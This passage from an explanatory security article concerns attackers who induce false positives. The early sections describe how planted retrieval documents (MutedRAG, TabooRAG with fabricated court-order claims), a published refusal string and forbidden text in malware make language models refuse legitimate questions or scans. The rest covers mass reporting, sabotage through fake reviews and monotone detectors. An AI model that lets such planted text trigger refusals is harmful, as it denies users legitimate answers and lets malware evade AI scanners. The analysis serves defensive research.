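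According to the paper, Anthropic uses Rapid Response in its safeguards, but the experiments did not test Anthropic's system. They used Google's Gemini models to write the variants. Before publishing, the researchers informed those they thought might be affected.

### Documents that make a model refuse

Many AI systems search a collection of documents before answering a question and give the most relevant ones to the model. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. If outsiders can add to the collection, for example by posting reviews, they can plant a document that makes the model refuse to answer.

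*Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) suggests several motives for inducing refusals. A business owner might want to keep bad reviews out of AI summaries, and an employee might want to hide customer complaints. These attackers need the loss to go unnoticed. A refusal attracts less suspicion than a false answer, because models often refuse and a refusal contains no claims to check.

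The attackers planted one document for each question they wanted to block. The system almost always retrieved the document for its target question, and never retrieved it for any other question in the tests. Depending on the model and the setup, the planted documents blocked 28% to 73% of the questions that the system had previously answered.

Not all of these were false positives. The attack tried to make the model reply that the answer might be harmful, that it might be misleading, or that the documents did not contain enough information. Only the first reply is close to an "unsafe" label, and it usually came from the main model rather than a separate guard. Models with higher safety scores tended to be easier to block, as expected from an attack that exploits reluctance to answer.

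*Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) introduced a simpler attack, MutedRAG, which plants openly forbidden requests in the documents to set off the model's safeguards. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared both attacks with its own, TabooRAG, on 200 questions from each of three collections. The table gives the range of attack success across the three collections for the oldest of the nine models tested and one of the newest. Any failure to answer counts as a success for the attacker.

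| Attack | Llama 3 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shafran and colleagues | 30–64% | 20–25% |
| MutedRAG | 68–75% | 2–6% |
| TabooRAG | 53–62% | 69–95% |

Newer models are better at ignoring instructions in the documents they retrieve, which probably explains why MutedRAG has nearly stopped working. Instead of instructions, TabooRAG plants a plausible document that makes the question look risky, for instance by claiming that a court has restricted the information. The model then refuses by applying its own rules to a false statement. This works only if the document is convincing. In one test that screened new documents for plausibility, leaving out the invented details cut the success rate from 75% to 11%.

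These documents also transfer well between models. In one test, GPT-5.2 wrote the documents and the attacker tested them only on Llama 3 8B. They blocked between 58% and 85% of the questions in one collection, depending on which of the other eight models answered, including 83% with GPT-5.2. The documents of Shafran and colleagues blocked at most 19% of questions when moved between the open models in their tests. Altered images transferred even less, because an image attack depends on how one particular guard processes pixels. Li and colleagues attribute their documents' success across models to the similar refusal rules of different companies' models. A document about a court order, for example, can affect any model that has learned to follow court orders.

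TabooRAG transfers well between models, which makes it less attractive to a rival provider, whose own model would probably refuse too. It suits someone who wants information to disappear from every AI service, although they would still need a separate document for each question.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

People have already used planted text to stop AI models from reading certain content, but no public report appears to describe real attackers using altered images or poisoned guard updates.

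The simplest example used a string that Anthropic had published so that developers could test how their programs handled a refusal. The string made the company's model, Claude, stop with a refusal. Frichette warned on the website Hacking the Cloud that outsiders could plant it in documents or other text that a program passes to the model. A single copy could block the rest of a conversation, because programs often send the earlier messages again with each new one. Anthropic has since changed this behaviour, according to zabuqasem's *Break LLM Workflows with Claude's Refusal Magic String*.

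At least two people seem to have used the string, which worked much like a planted antivirus signature. In *The Refusal String Attack*, a blog post written in the voice of an AI agent, clawtom (2026) says that someone put the string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page and that the agent's session ended every time it fetched the page. The blogger aphyr described embedding the string in web pages to stop Claude from reading them.

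Malware authors have tried something similar. The security company ESET found a fake request for help with building a nuclear weapon in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used against a target in Ukraine. The request was in a comment, which has no effect when the script runs. ESET believes its purpose was to make an AI code scanner refuse to read the rest of the script, but does not report whether this worked.

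The script is malicious, but an analyst's request to examine it is legitimate. If a guard rejects that request, the attacker induces a false positive and may also get the malware past the scanner. JFrog points out that this kind of malware can succeed if the model stops reading the file, even if it never calls the file safe. The attacker can therefore gain directly, without waiting for anyone to lose trust in the guard.

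Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, covers a similar case and notes that conventional scanning methods still work. Embedding such text mainly endangers systems that give a file straight to a language model without marking it as untrusted. A scanner could also treat a refusal as a reason to look more closely, since ordinary programs rarely contain requests about nuclear weapons. But a saboteur could then add such a request to somebody else's harmless program to get it flagged.

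## Blocking people through false reports, reviews and reputation scores

Online platforms judge an account, shop or website partly by what other people do to it. They count users' complaints, look for bought reviews and links, and check whether a sender's mail goes to people who never asked for it. An attacker can supply this evidence without altering anything the victim wrote or sold. In the terms of the 2004 game, the attacker changes only the features that describe how third parties appear to have treated an instance, not those that describe the victim's own content.

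Complaints are good evidence when they come from people who act independently. Suppose one account in 100 breaks the rules, and a viewer is ten times as likely to complain about such an account as about an innocent one. Three independent complaints raise the probability of guilt from 1% to about 91%. If one person sent all three from different accounts, they are worth at most one complaint, which raises the probability to about 9%. A platform that just counts complaints makes the same mistake as someone who treats copied antivirus verdicts as independent.

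### Mass reporting on Facebook

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses the term "mass reporting" for coordinated false complaints meant to get an account or post removed. It began developing a policy against this in early 2021, as Nimmo, Agranovich and colleagues explain in *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022). Its reports describe networks in several countries:

| Network | What Meta removed | Main targets |
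|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, 2021 | Accounts (the announcement gives no total) | Activists and other critics of the government |
| Russia, 2022 | About 200 accounts | People in Ukraine and Russia |
| Indonesia, 2022 | About 2,800 accounts, Groups and Pages | Wahhabi Muslims in Indonesia |
| Bolivia, 2022 | 1,041 Facebook accounts, 450 Pages, 14 Groups and 130 Instagram accounts | News organisations and the opposition |

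Gleicher (2021) reports in *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* that the Vietnamese network sent hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints. Many of its operators also ran fake accounts that posed as their targets, then reported the real accounts as impostors. Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam's government* quotes Meta's description of this trick, which the Indonesian network used too. A moderator who checks such a complaint finds two accounts with the same name and picture, and has to work out which one is real.

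The networks also hid their planning. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* says that the Russian network used a cooking-themed Facebook Group with about 50 members to choose its targets, and that it filed more reports shortly before the invasion of Ukraine. Members of the Indonesian network replaced letters with numbers in posts about their targets.

*Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Franklin and colleagues, 2023) linked the Bolivian network to the government and the ruling party. Only some of the network's fake accounts filed reports, and many of its accounts and Pages posed as news outlets or spread government messages, so its total size overstates the reporting campaign. The same report describes a Cuban network that urged people to report critics of the government, without success.

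These figures show that people, some with links to a government, attempt mass reporting on a large scale. They provide little evidence of how often it works, because Meta counts the attackers' accounts it removed, not the targets who lost theirs. They also cover only the networks that Meta found.

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026) describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan, which Meta believes someone was storing for later use as "pre-aged" accounts. Mass reporting is not one of the report's five subjects, and Meta doesn't connect these accounts with false complaints. But a platform that gives more weight to complaints from older accounts would be vulnerable to anyone who could buy such accounts in bulk.

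### Copyright notices against Albanian protesters

In the same month, Albanian activists were losing their Instagram accounts. They had been protesting since May against a luxury resort planned for a protected stretch of coast. On 31 August the campaign group Repro Uncensored said it had confirmed dozens of cases, most of which appeared to involve coordinated copyright complaints. The group's *Coordinated Digital Attacks Target Activists Documenting Albania’s Flamingo Revolution* reports that some accounts received several notices within minutes. At least one person who filed complaints admitted receiving $1,800 in cryptocurrency for taking down multiple accounts.

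Some users received notices about material they had made themselves, according to Skai.gr's *H Meta μπλοκάρει λογαριασμούς στο Instagram που αντιδρούν στο τουριστικό project* (2026). Agron Shehaj, the leader of an opposition party, also lost access to his account. Meta said it was reviewing the cases and had already restored some accounts it had removed by mistake, according to InternetUA's *Meta блокує акаунти албанців, які протестують проти курорту, пов’язаного з зятем Трампа* (2026), which cites a Politico article. Other users faced limits on live broadcasts and joint posts.

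The confession is strong evidence that someone paid for at least some of the removals, but not that the same client was behind them all. Some may have been mistakes. In July, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that Meta's automated moderation was deleting accounts in error and that appeals often went to another automated system. Shehaj said hundreds of accounts were closed overnight, while the published counts are in the dozens.

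False copyright complaints are more useful to an attacker than false reports of hate speech. A moderator can refute a false hate-speech report by reading the post, even if many people reported it, but can't tell who owns a video by watching it. Under US law, a platform that promptly removes material after a valid notice is generally protected from liability for its user's infringement, but it risks losing that protection if it waits for proof of ownership.

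### Planted posts and five-star reviews

An online group is easier to attack than a personal account because its members supply most of its content. A saboteur can join, post prohibited material and report it, hoping the platform will close the whole group. Administrators of several large Facebook groups complained of such attacks in 2019, and some hid their groups from strangers. Their complaints are weaker evidence than Meta's investigations, because an administrator who lost a group could rarely tell who had posted the material or why.

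Marketplace sellers have also attacked competitors by buying fake five-star reviews for their products. Amazon forbids sellers to buy reviews, so a seller who suddenly receives them looks guilty. A 2018 Verge article, partly reproduced in The Lowdown Blog's *Self-Dealing In the $175 Billion Amazon Marketplace* (2019), describes how this happened to Zac Plansky, who sold rifle scopes. Plansky reported the strange reviews to Amazon, but two weeks later Amazon accused him of manipulating reviews, removed his listings and froze his funds. It took him weeks to get the shop back.

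The case rests largely on one seller's account, although a consultant who helps suspended sellers told The Verge that she had seen the scheme before. According to the article, the best reviews for sabotage are obviously fraudulent, for instance ones in broken English about an unrelated product. Sellers who buy reviews for their own shops want convincing ones, so clumsy reviews are some evidence of sabotage. But if Amazon excused sellers on that ground, saboteurs could switch to more convincing reviews, although these would help the victim's sales until somebody detected them.

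### When the same evidence fits the cheat and the victim

Amazon finds it hard to tell who paid for fake reviews, because they look much the same whoever bought them. If it always suspends sellers who have fake reviews, sellers can get their rivals suspended by buying fake reviews for them, but if it never does, sellers can buy reviews for themselves and blame a rival when Amazon notices. Longreads quotes The Verge's observation that sellers quickly find ways to use each of Amazon's clean-up efforts against one another.

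A small calculation shows when no suspension policy can deter both. Let c be the cost of the reviews, G what a cheat gains from them if Amazon takes no action, L what a suspended seller loses, and R what a rival gains from the suspension. If Amazon suspends a seller with fake reviews with probability q, a cheat can expect

(1 − q) · G − q · L − c,

and a saboteur can expect

q · R − c.

Suppose the reviews cost 200 dollars, G is 2,000, L is 18,000 and R is 4,000.

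| Chance of suspension (q) | Cheat's expected profit, in dollars | Saboteur's expected profit, in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,800 | −200 |
| 7% | 400 | 80 |
| 20% | −2,200 | 600 |
| 100% | −18,200 | 3,800 |

Cheating stops being profitable once q reaches 9%, but sabotage becomes profitable above 5%, so no value of q deters both. Longer suspensions would deter cheats at a lower q, but they would probably also increase the rival's gain from sabotage. Making fake reviews more expensive reduces the profit from both. If they cost more than about 333 dollars in this example, Amazon could choose a q that deters both.

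### Ignoring links instead of punishing them

A platform can also remove the benefit of suspicious activity without punishing anyone. Search engines treat a link from one website to another partly as a recommendation, so site owners buy links to rise in the results. When Google began to lower the ranking of sites with many bought links, owners feared that a competitor might point spam links at their sites.

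Since 2012, Google has let site owners disavow links, which asks Google to ignore them. In 2016 it announced that Penguin, its system against link spam, would discount spam links instead of lowering the ranking of the whole site. Google therefore maintains that hostile links should rarely harm a site, although its staff can still penalise a site that they believe has manipulated links. Outsiders can't easily check Google's claim, because a site's ranking may fall for many other reasons at the same time.

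If the platform simply ignores the evidence, a saboteur gains nothing, but cheats are deterred only if the platform finds nearly all of it. In the review example, a cheat who only risks having the reviews removed still profits unless Amazon removes at least 90% of them. If the penalty is suspension, a 9% chance of being suspended is enough to make cheating unprofitable.

Disavowing a link is some evidence of innocence, because an innocent owner loses nothing by it while a cheat gives up something they paid for, but it doesn't prove who placed the link. Plansky's early report to Amazon should have counted in his favour for the same reason, though it would not have been conclusive, because a cheat could report a few clumsy reviews to make the convincing ones look genuine.

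### Newsletter sign-ups and blocklists

Someone can make a legitimate newsletter look like spam by entering strangers' addresses in its sign-up form. In August 2016, bots entered over 100 government addresses in such forms, at more than 1,000 requests a minute. Spamhaus' *Subscription Bombing* (2016) calls this a denial-of-service attack on the mailboxes, which became unusable for a considerable time.

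Spamhaus, whose blocklist many internet providers use to reject mail, responded by listing the largest sources of the flood, including companies that send newsletters for many clients. Krebs on Security reported that clients soon told these companies they were having trouble getting their mail delivered. Word to the Wise's *Subscription bombing, ESPs and Spamhaus* (2016) put the number of listed networks in the tens but said that most of the listings weren't blocking mail, so the harm to senders may have been limited.

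The blocked newsletters seem to have been a side effect, since the attacker was targeting the mailboxes. But a rival could use the same method to get a sender listed. Spamhaus was right that the mail to the government addresses was unsolicited. The false positives were the newsletters that other people had asked for, sent from the same networks.

Senders can avoid this ambiguity with confirmed opt-in. The sender emails a link to each new address and adds the address to the list only after someone clicks the link. A saboteur can't confirm a subscription without access to the mailbox. A spammer who bought a list of addresses can't blame forged sign-ups either, because an honest sender would have records of the clicks. Spamhaus's conditions for removing a listing included confirmed opt-in and a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out of the sign-up form.

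Requiring confirmation did not stop the flood of email. At one company, bots signed up nine addresses more than 9,000 times each, which produced 81,000 confirmation emails. CircleID (2016) quotes Spamhaus's chief executive, Steve Linford, as saying that most of the lists in the attack sent only a confirmation request, and that the problem was the "open" lists that subscribed every address without checking. An audit of the top 200 online retailers, cited by the Internet Society, found that only 3% used a CAPTCHA and only 6% confirmed subscriptions.

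Complaint counts were misleading here too. Word to the Wise's *Ongoing subscription form abuse* (2016) points out that they suit ordinary spam, which harms many people slightly, but this attack severely harmed a few. Nine people with ruined mailboxes can produce far fewer complaints than a network that mass-reports innocent targets.

### Proof of who paid

Marketplaces could apply the same principle to reviews by suspending a seller only when they can prove that the seller paid for its own reviews, and by punishing anyone they can prove paid for a rival's reviews. In the earlier example, suppose Amazon can prove who paid in 10% of cases and the penalty for either offence is 18,000 dollars. A cheat then loses 200 dollars on average, and a saboteur loses 2,000. The saboteur gains nothing because the victim keeps selling.

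If Amazon can prove the payment in only 3% of cases, sabotage still loses money, but a cheat makes $1,200 on average. Requiring proof therefore protects innocent sellers even when proof is rare, but rarer proof leads to more cheating.

This assumes nobody can forge the proof. A saboteur might open an account with a review seller in the victim's name, and a marketplace that accepted the name as proof would suspend the victim after all. A payment from the shop's existing bank account would be much better evidence. But if marketplaces required that evidence, professional cheats would pay through a friend or in cryptocurrency, and the rule would mostly catch careless ones.

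Platforms have better records of planted posts because they can see who posted the material and whether an administrator approved it. A platform could hold administrators responsible only for posts they approved or left up after a warning. But a group could still share prohibited material by posting it from throwaway accounts and removing it after each warning, so the platform would also have to consider how often this happened.

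Links usually leave no such record. Anyone can publish a page that links to a competitor, and any payment takes place where the search engine can't see it. The Albanian case falls in between. A copyright complaint names a complainant, whom Meta could bar from filing more, but a false name is easy to give and a cryptocurrency payment may not reveal the client. Meta could protect the account holder without identifying the client by requiring evidence of copyright ownership before it disables an account, though genuine copyright owners would then wait longer for it to act.

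## Defences and the cost of protecting only one class

Spammers pad spam with innocent words, and malware authors pad malicious programs with harmless code. A monotone classifier defeats padding because adding content can never lower the score. Formally, if every feature of x' is at least as large as the same feature of x, then f(x') ≥ f(x). The same property helps a saboteur, because anything added to a harmless file either leaves its score unchanged or pushes it towards the threshold.

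Suppose a detector flags every file that scores 5 or more:

| File | Ordinary classifier | Monotone classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Malware with suspicious content worth 7 | 7, flagged | 7, flagged |
| The same malware with harmless padding worth −4 | 3, passed | 7, flagged |
| Harmless program with suspicious content worth 2 and harmless content worth −3 | −1, passed | 2, passed |
| The same program after a saboteur adds content worth 4 | 3, passed | 6, flagged |

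The monotone classifier gives harmless content no weight, so padding the malware with it doesn't help the malware evade detection. But the harmless program also gets no credit for its harmless content, so it lacks the margin that would have kept it from being flagged after the saboteur's addition. This comparison is simplified, since two real classifiers would also differ in their other weights and thresholds, and ordinary detectors can be easy to sabotage too.

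Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) point out in *More Is Never Less* that if someone copied all the features of a malicious program into a harmless one, a monotone detector would score the result at least as high as the malware. An attacker who can copy every feature of a program the detector already catches is therefore certain to cause a false positive.

No useful detector can resist unlimited additions to both malicious and benign programs. For any two programs A and B, adding B's features to A gives the same set of features as adding A's to B. If additions never change a label, A and B must both have the same label as the combination, so the detector must give every program the same label. A defender has to limit what people can add, or accept that additions will cause either false positives or false negatives.

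### Why designers protect the malicious class

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, chose to prevent evasion because attackers have "less incentive" to get harmless programs flagged. They kept only features that a malware author can't easily change to make a program look harmless. It is easy to import extra library functions, open extra files or strip a trusted company's digital signature from a program, but hard to do the reverse. The easy changes make a program look more malicious, so a saboteur can use them to get a harmless program flagged. The model's second most used feature was whether a program was packed, meaning compressed or encrypted to hide its contents, and anyone can pack a harmless program with standard tools.

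In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) give a similar reason, that someone who writes a harmless program has "no desire" to see it detected as malware. That is true of nearly everyone who writes one, but their rivals may want it detected. In *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023) go further, saying that someone crafting spam pushes the filter towards "not spam", "never conversely". The dictionary attack on SpamBayes is a counterexample, since its sender writes spam to get legitimate mail blocked. Incer and colleagues' claim is the most defensible of the three because it concerns how often attackers have such a motive, without denying that the motive exists.

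Fleshman and colleagues made their classifiers monotone by forbidding negative weights. Appending harmless-looking content got 95.4% of malware past the ordinary version of MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, but only 0.6% past the constrained version. The remaining evasions happened because the padding at the end of short files slightly raised the network's malware score, and the appended content replaced some of that padding. *Mal2GCN* (2021) traces the weakness to the layer that turns bytes into numbers, which prevents the network from being truly monotone even if its weights are non-negative. Other researchers have since evaded the constrained network.

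Later work has strengthened the protection without extending it to harmless files. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, call a detector robust if the attacker's permitted changes can never turn a "malicious" verdict into a "benign" one. They prove that any such detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier working on suitably transformed features. The conflict therefore arises in any detector that fully meets this definition, because the permitted changes can only move its verdict towards "malicious".

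Herzog and colleagues built MalSets, a monotone detector for Android apps. It converts each feature of an app into a list of 200 numbers and keeps only the highest value in each position, so no amount of harmless content can dilute a suspicious feature. None of the five attacks they tested got malware past it. They acknowledge that someone could poison MalSets by adding malicious features to harmless apps, and leave that attack to future work.

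One-sided protection also makes detectors less accurate when nobody attacks:

| Test | Measure | Ordinary version | Monotone version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incer and colleagues, Windows malware | Malware caught at about 1% false positives | 74.6% | 61.9% |
| Fleshman and colleagues, MalConv | Accuracy | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| Fleshman and colleagues, spam from 2006 | Accuracy | 96.5% | 82.6% |
| Fleshman and colleagues, spam from 2007 | Accuracy | 99.7% | 93.6% |
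| Herzog and colleagues, Android malware | F1, which combines precision and recall | 48.1 | 38.4 |

Fleshman and colleagues consider the loss acceptable for malware because it consists mostly of missed malware, which antivirus companies prefer to false positives. In the 2006 spam test, however, 8.8% of the messages that the monotone filter flagged were legitimate, compared with 2.6% for the ordinary filter, because innocent words could no longer offset suspicious ones in the same message.

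Training on disguised malware, the usual alternative defence against evasion, can also cause false positives, even if no attacker is trying to induce them. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) notes that this training drastically raised the false positive rate in earlier studies.

### A guarantee that works in one direction

Pfrommer and colleagues allow an attacker to remove or change content as well as add it, but limit the total change. They use a convex score, one whose graph curves upwards, so that it never drops below its tangent at any point. The slope at a malicious instance therefore limits how fast the score can fall, which gives a minimum distance the attacker has to cover:

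distance ≥ score / slope.

(The full formula also divides by a constant that depends on how the classifier transforms its inputs.)

Suppose the score is x² − 4 and the detector flags anything above 0. A malicious instance at x = 3 scores 5, and the slope there is 6, so the attacker must move it by at least 5/6, or about 0.83. The true distance to the threshold is 1. A harmless instance at x = 0.5 scores −3.75, and the slope there is 1. The same calculation gives 3.75 as the minimum move for a saboteur, but 1.5 is enough, because the slope of a convex score can increase along the way. This calculation therefore gives no guarantee for harmless instances. The defender can enlarge the guarantee for malicious ones by lowering the threshold, but this reduces accuracy on harmless ones.

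### Protecting both classes a little

If attackers can make only limited changes, a defender can leave a margin on both sides of the threshold. *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues, 2012) trains a classifier against the worst change an attacker could make to each malicious instance. The paper assumes that nobody alters legitimate mail but notes that the model can drop this assumption. Its formula multiplies the change by (1 + y)/2, where y is 1 for malicious instances and −1 for innocent ones, which makes the change zero for innocent ones. A two-class version would include a worst-case change for each class.

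Defending both classes requires a wider gap between their scores. Suppose malware scores 7 and harmless files score 2. If attackers can lower malware's score by 3 and nobody alters harmless files, a threshold of 3 separates the two classes. If saboteurs can also raise the score of harmless files by 3, altered malware scores 4 and altered harmless files score 5, so no threshold works. If each side can change scores by at most 2, a threshold of 4.5 still separates them. Zhou and colleagues found that preparing for much stronger attacks than actually occur makes a classifier perform worse, so a defender shouldn't assume large changes on both sides just to be safe.

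Features that are hard to change in either direction would help protect both classes, but Gimenez and colleagues argue that malware detection has very few of them. Adding useless material to a program changes nearly everything a detector can measure without running it.

Defenders can also combine classifiers. Incer and colleagues tested a rule that flags a program if either a monotone or an ordinary classifier does. It caught 73% of malware at about 1% false positives, nearly as much as the ordinary classifier alone, and 56% of the malware remained detectable under any permitted change. But a saboteur then needs to fool only one of the two classifiers. Requiring both to flag a program would make sabotage harder but evasion easier.

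Microsoft added monotone models to its Defender antivirus in late 2018 and runs them beside ordinary ones. One monotone model blocks malware on about 200,000 devices a month that nothing else in the system catches. Another model combines all the scores, which could protect a harmless program from being blocked if the ordinary models score it as strongly benign. But whenever the ordinary models' scores can outweigh a monotone model's, padding can work again.

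Fleshman and colleagues suggest normally using an ordinary classifier and switching to a monotone one during an attack. A saboteur could exploit this by sending crudely padded malware to trigger the switch, then adding suspicious content to harmless files while the monotone classifier is in use.

### Checking where the input came from

Many of the attacks in earlier sections depend on a false sender, and changing the classifier's scores cannot correct that. For email, three standards help. SPF lets a domain's owner publish a list of servers that may send its mail, and DKIM lets the sending server add a cryptographic signature. DMARC checks that the domain in the visible "From" address matches one that passed either test, and lets the owner ask other servers to quarantine or reject mail that fails.

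An email filter that ties reputation to authenticated domains won't lower a company's reputation over spam that forges its address. But authentication proves only that a domain accepted responsibility for the message. Spammers can set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC for their own domains, and a saboteur can still post a website comment that puts suspicious words into a notification the site signs.

Authentication also creates false positives. A forwarded message arrives from a server that isn't on the original domain's SPF list, and a mailing list that adds a footer usually breaks the DKIM signature. If the domain's owner has asked receivers to reject mail that fails authentication, they may reject legitimate mail even when there is no attack.

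Attackers can use a mail service's valid signature against it. An attacker opens an account with the service, sends one spam message to themselves, and then resends the signed copy to millions of strangers. The signature stays valid because it doesn't cover the delivery addresses. Recipients complain, and the service's reputation suffers for a message it sent only once. Services can make signatures expire quickly, but then a delayed legitimate message may fail the check.

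### Limiting what one source can change

A defender can also limit how much any one source contributes to the training data or the complaint count. In the SpamBayes example, 101 attack messages raised the score of a rare word from 0.09 to 0.83. If the filter learned from only one message per sender, an attacker with one address would raise the score to 0.13, and would need 19 addresses to reach 0.5.

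Letting a filter learn from only one message per sender or reporting user stops low-effort attacks from a single account, but it also discards legitimate evidence. A company may receive most of its legitimate mail from a few large customers, and a filter that trains on one message from each will learn little of their vocabulary. A careful user who reports the first hundred messages of a new spam campaign will have no more influence than someone who reports one.

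The limit's effectiveness depends on how well the defender can tell sources apart. Attackers can buy accounts in bulk, including old ones, and if the limit applies to whole domains, they can use up other people's share. If a filter accepts 100 corrections a day from users of one free mail provider, an attacker who submits 100 every morning blocks all other corrections from that provider for the rest of the day, including reports that the filter has blocked legitimate mail.

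### Pausing training when false positives rise

Reject On Negative Impact tests each new training message separately. A simpler defence is to monitor the whole detector and stop training when it flags too much trusted, harmless data. Kloft and Laskov (2012) studied this in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. Their detector keeps a running average of past traffic, called the centre, and flags anything too far from it. An attacker can slowly move the centre towards a planned attack by sending traffic just inside the permitted distance, always on the same side.

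Suppose normal traffic is spread evenly between −0.8 and 0.8, the centre starts at 0, and the detector flags anything more than 1 away from it. An attack at 1.5 passes once the centre reaches 0.5, but the detector then flags everything below −0.5, which is 19% of normal traffic. If training stops when false positives reach 1%, the centre gets no further than about 0.22. Kloft and Laskov studied an attacker who wanted evasion and whose attack could be detected by the false positives it caused. They proved that such a limit puts a strict upper bound on the attacker's progress.

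The same limit caps the damage when a saboteur aims for false positives, provided the saboteur can't influence the trusted data. But the defender can't easily tell an attack from ordinary change. Incer and colleagues trained a monotone classifier on data up to March 2013 and tested it on later programs. Its false positive rate rose from 1.0% to 9.1% by February 2014 without any poisoning, and the ordinary classifier did no better. More training would correct this kind of error, but the limit would have stopped it.

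A spammer can also cause enough false positives to make the defender pause training, so that the filter doesn't learn about the next campaign. The defender could return to an earlier version of the filter and train it only on mail from long-established senders, but this would still slow the response to new spam.

### Releasing new rules in stages

A company can run a new rule silently at first, recording what it would have blocked, then enable it for 1% of customers and later for everyone. Unlike a check against stored traffic, this tests the rule on current data, and it limits how many people a mistake harms.

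Staged release can miss the same false positives as a corpus check. The first stage might not include a computer that has a rare program, and a signature that matches next week's date will look harmless at every stage that ends this week. Slower stages catch more mistakes but leave most customers without protection against new malware for longer.

An attacker who buys the product may be in the first stage of the rollout and see the new rule before most customers have it. A malware author then has time to change the malware. The attacker could also report false positives that never happened, hoping the company withdraws a correct rule. The company should therefore ask for the blocked file and reproduce the error before it acts.

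### Holding a message instead of blocking it

A binary detector must treat a doubtful message as either safe or dangerous. Quarantine adds a third choice, which has mixed effects on a saboteur.

Take the mildest penalties from the 2004 game (−10 for a blocked legitimate message). If p is the probability that a message is spam, passing it is worth 1 − 2p on average and blocking it is worth 11p − 10. With only these two choices, the filter should block when p exceeds 85%. Now suppose the filter can also hold a message for review, and that the delay and the work make this worth 0 for either class:

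| Probability of spam | Best response |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | Pass |
| 50% to 91% | Hold |
| Above 91% | Block |

With quarantine, a saboteur has to make a message look more suspicious than before to get it blocked outright, but a much lower level of suspicion is enough to get it delayed. Quarantine therefore protects people who can wait, but it makes the attack easier for a contractor who wants a rival's bid to miss a deadline.

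The defender can adjust the response according to how much harm a delay would cause. A mail filter might deliver a doubtful message with its links disabled, and a platform might stop an account from posting but leave its old posts online. These milder measures also benefit spammers and cheats, so they suit cases where the defender can still undo the harm of a missed attack.

### When the review queue fills up

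Holding messages works only if somebody reviews them. Suppose reviewers can handle 500 cases a day and normally receive 300. If an attacker adds 700 a day, the backlog grows by 500 a day, and after ten days a new case waits ten days for review.

The defender must decide what happens to blocked cases that nobody has reviewed yet. If they stay blocked, the saboteur has succeeded, and if the system releases them after a deadline, a spammer can flood the review queue and wait for the deadline. Reviewing similar cases together helps against simple floods. Charging a deposit for each appeal, refunded if the appeal succeeds, would deter attackers who file thousands, but it would also deter innocent users who are poor or doubt they will win.

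Attackers can also influence which cases people review. Herzog and colleagues simulated a detector that sends analysts the 400 apps with the most uncertain classifications each month and then learns from their labels. Against the version without the monotone constraint, an attacker who disguised malware just enough to evade detection reduced F1 from 48.1 to 36.7. An attacker who disguised it further, until the detector classified it as harmless with high confidence and analysts were unlikely to see it, reduced F1 to 30.3. A saboteur might similarly keep an altered harmless app out of the review queue by making the detector classify it as malware with high confidence.

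Sending analysts a random sample of confident decisions would expose some of these errors. This leaves analysts less time for doubtful cases, but the attacker can't avoid the sampling by changing the score. Appeals reveal the errors that matter most to users, but only if users know that something was blocked. Guilty users also appeal, so a detector that learns from every successful appeal gives attackers another way to poison it.

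### Testing each class separately

The false positive rate on ordinary data doesn't measure how easily an attacker can raise it. Most tests of resistance to attack don't measure this either, because they alter only malicious instances. Gimenez and colleagues, for example, ran eight attacks on 200 malware samples and none on harmless programs. Shi and colleagues say that research on guard models has likewise focused more on missed harm than on false positives.

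Results from Kozák and Jureček show why this matters. They used one tool, MAB-Malware, against two detectors and altered each class separately:

| Detector | Altered harmless programs flagged | Altered malware passed |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 84.1% | 74.8% |
| MalConv | 65.0% | 91.0% |

A buyer who tested only altered malware would choose the decision trees, but one worried about sabotage would choose MalConv. Neither detector did well. Kozák and Jureček left out files that the detector had already misclassified, so a full test should include those ordinary errors.

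The rates of missed malware and false positives have to be measured at the same threshold. Otherwise a vendor could report resistance to evasion at a low threshold and resistance to sabotage at a high one, even though a customer can only run the detector at one threshold at a time. In the extreme case, the vendor could report that the detector misses no malware when it flags every file and blocks no harmless files when it flags none.

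The buyer also needs an estimate of how many harmless instances a saboteur can reach. Suppose detector A wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary harmless files and 80% of altered ones, while detector B flags 0.5% and 10%. If a saboteur can alter a share s of all harmless files, the overall false positive rates are

A: 0.1% × (1 − s) + 80% × s

B: 0.5% × (1 − s) + 10% × s.

A is better when s is below about 0.57%. At s = 1%, A wrongly flags 0.90% of harmless files and B flags 0.60%. The usual test covers only s = 0, so A would always score better on it.

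The strength of the simulated attack also matters. Kozák and Jureček cite an earlier attempt to get harmless programs flagged, which raised the false positive rates of the same two kinds of detector by only 3.45% and 14.29%. Judged by that attempt alone, both would have seemed fairly safe. Reversing an evasion tool is a convenient start, but it may miss easier methods that only a saboteur would use, such as copying a known malware signature into a harmless file, stripping the file's digital signature or sending false complaints about its author.
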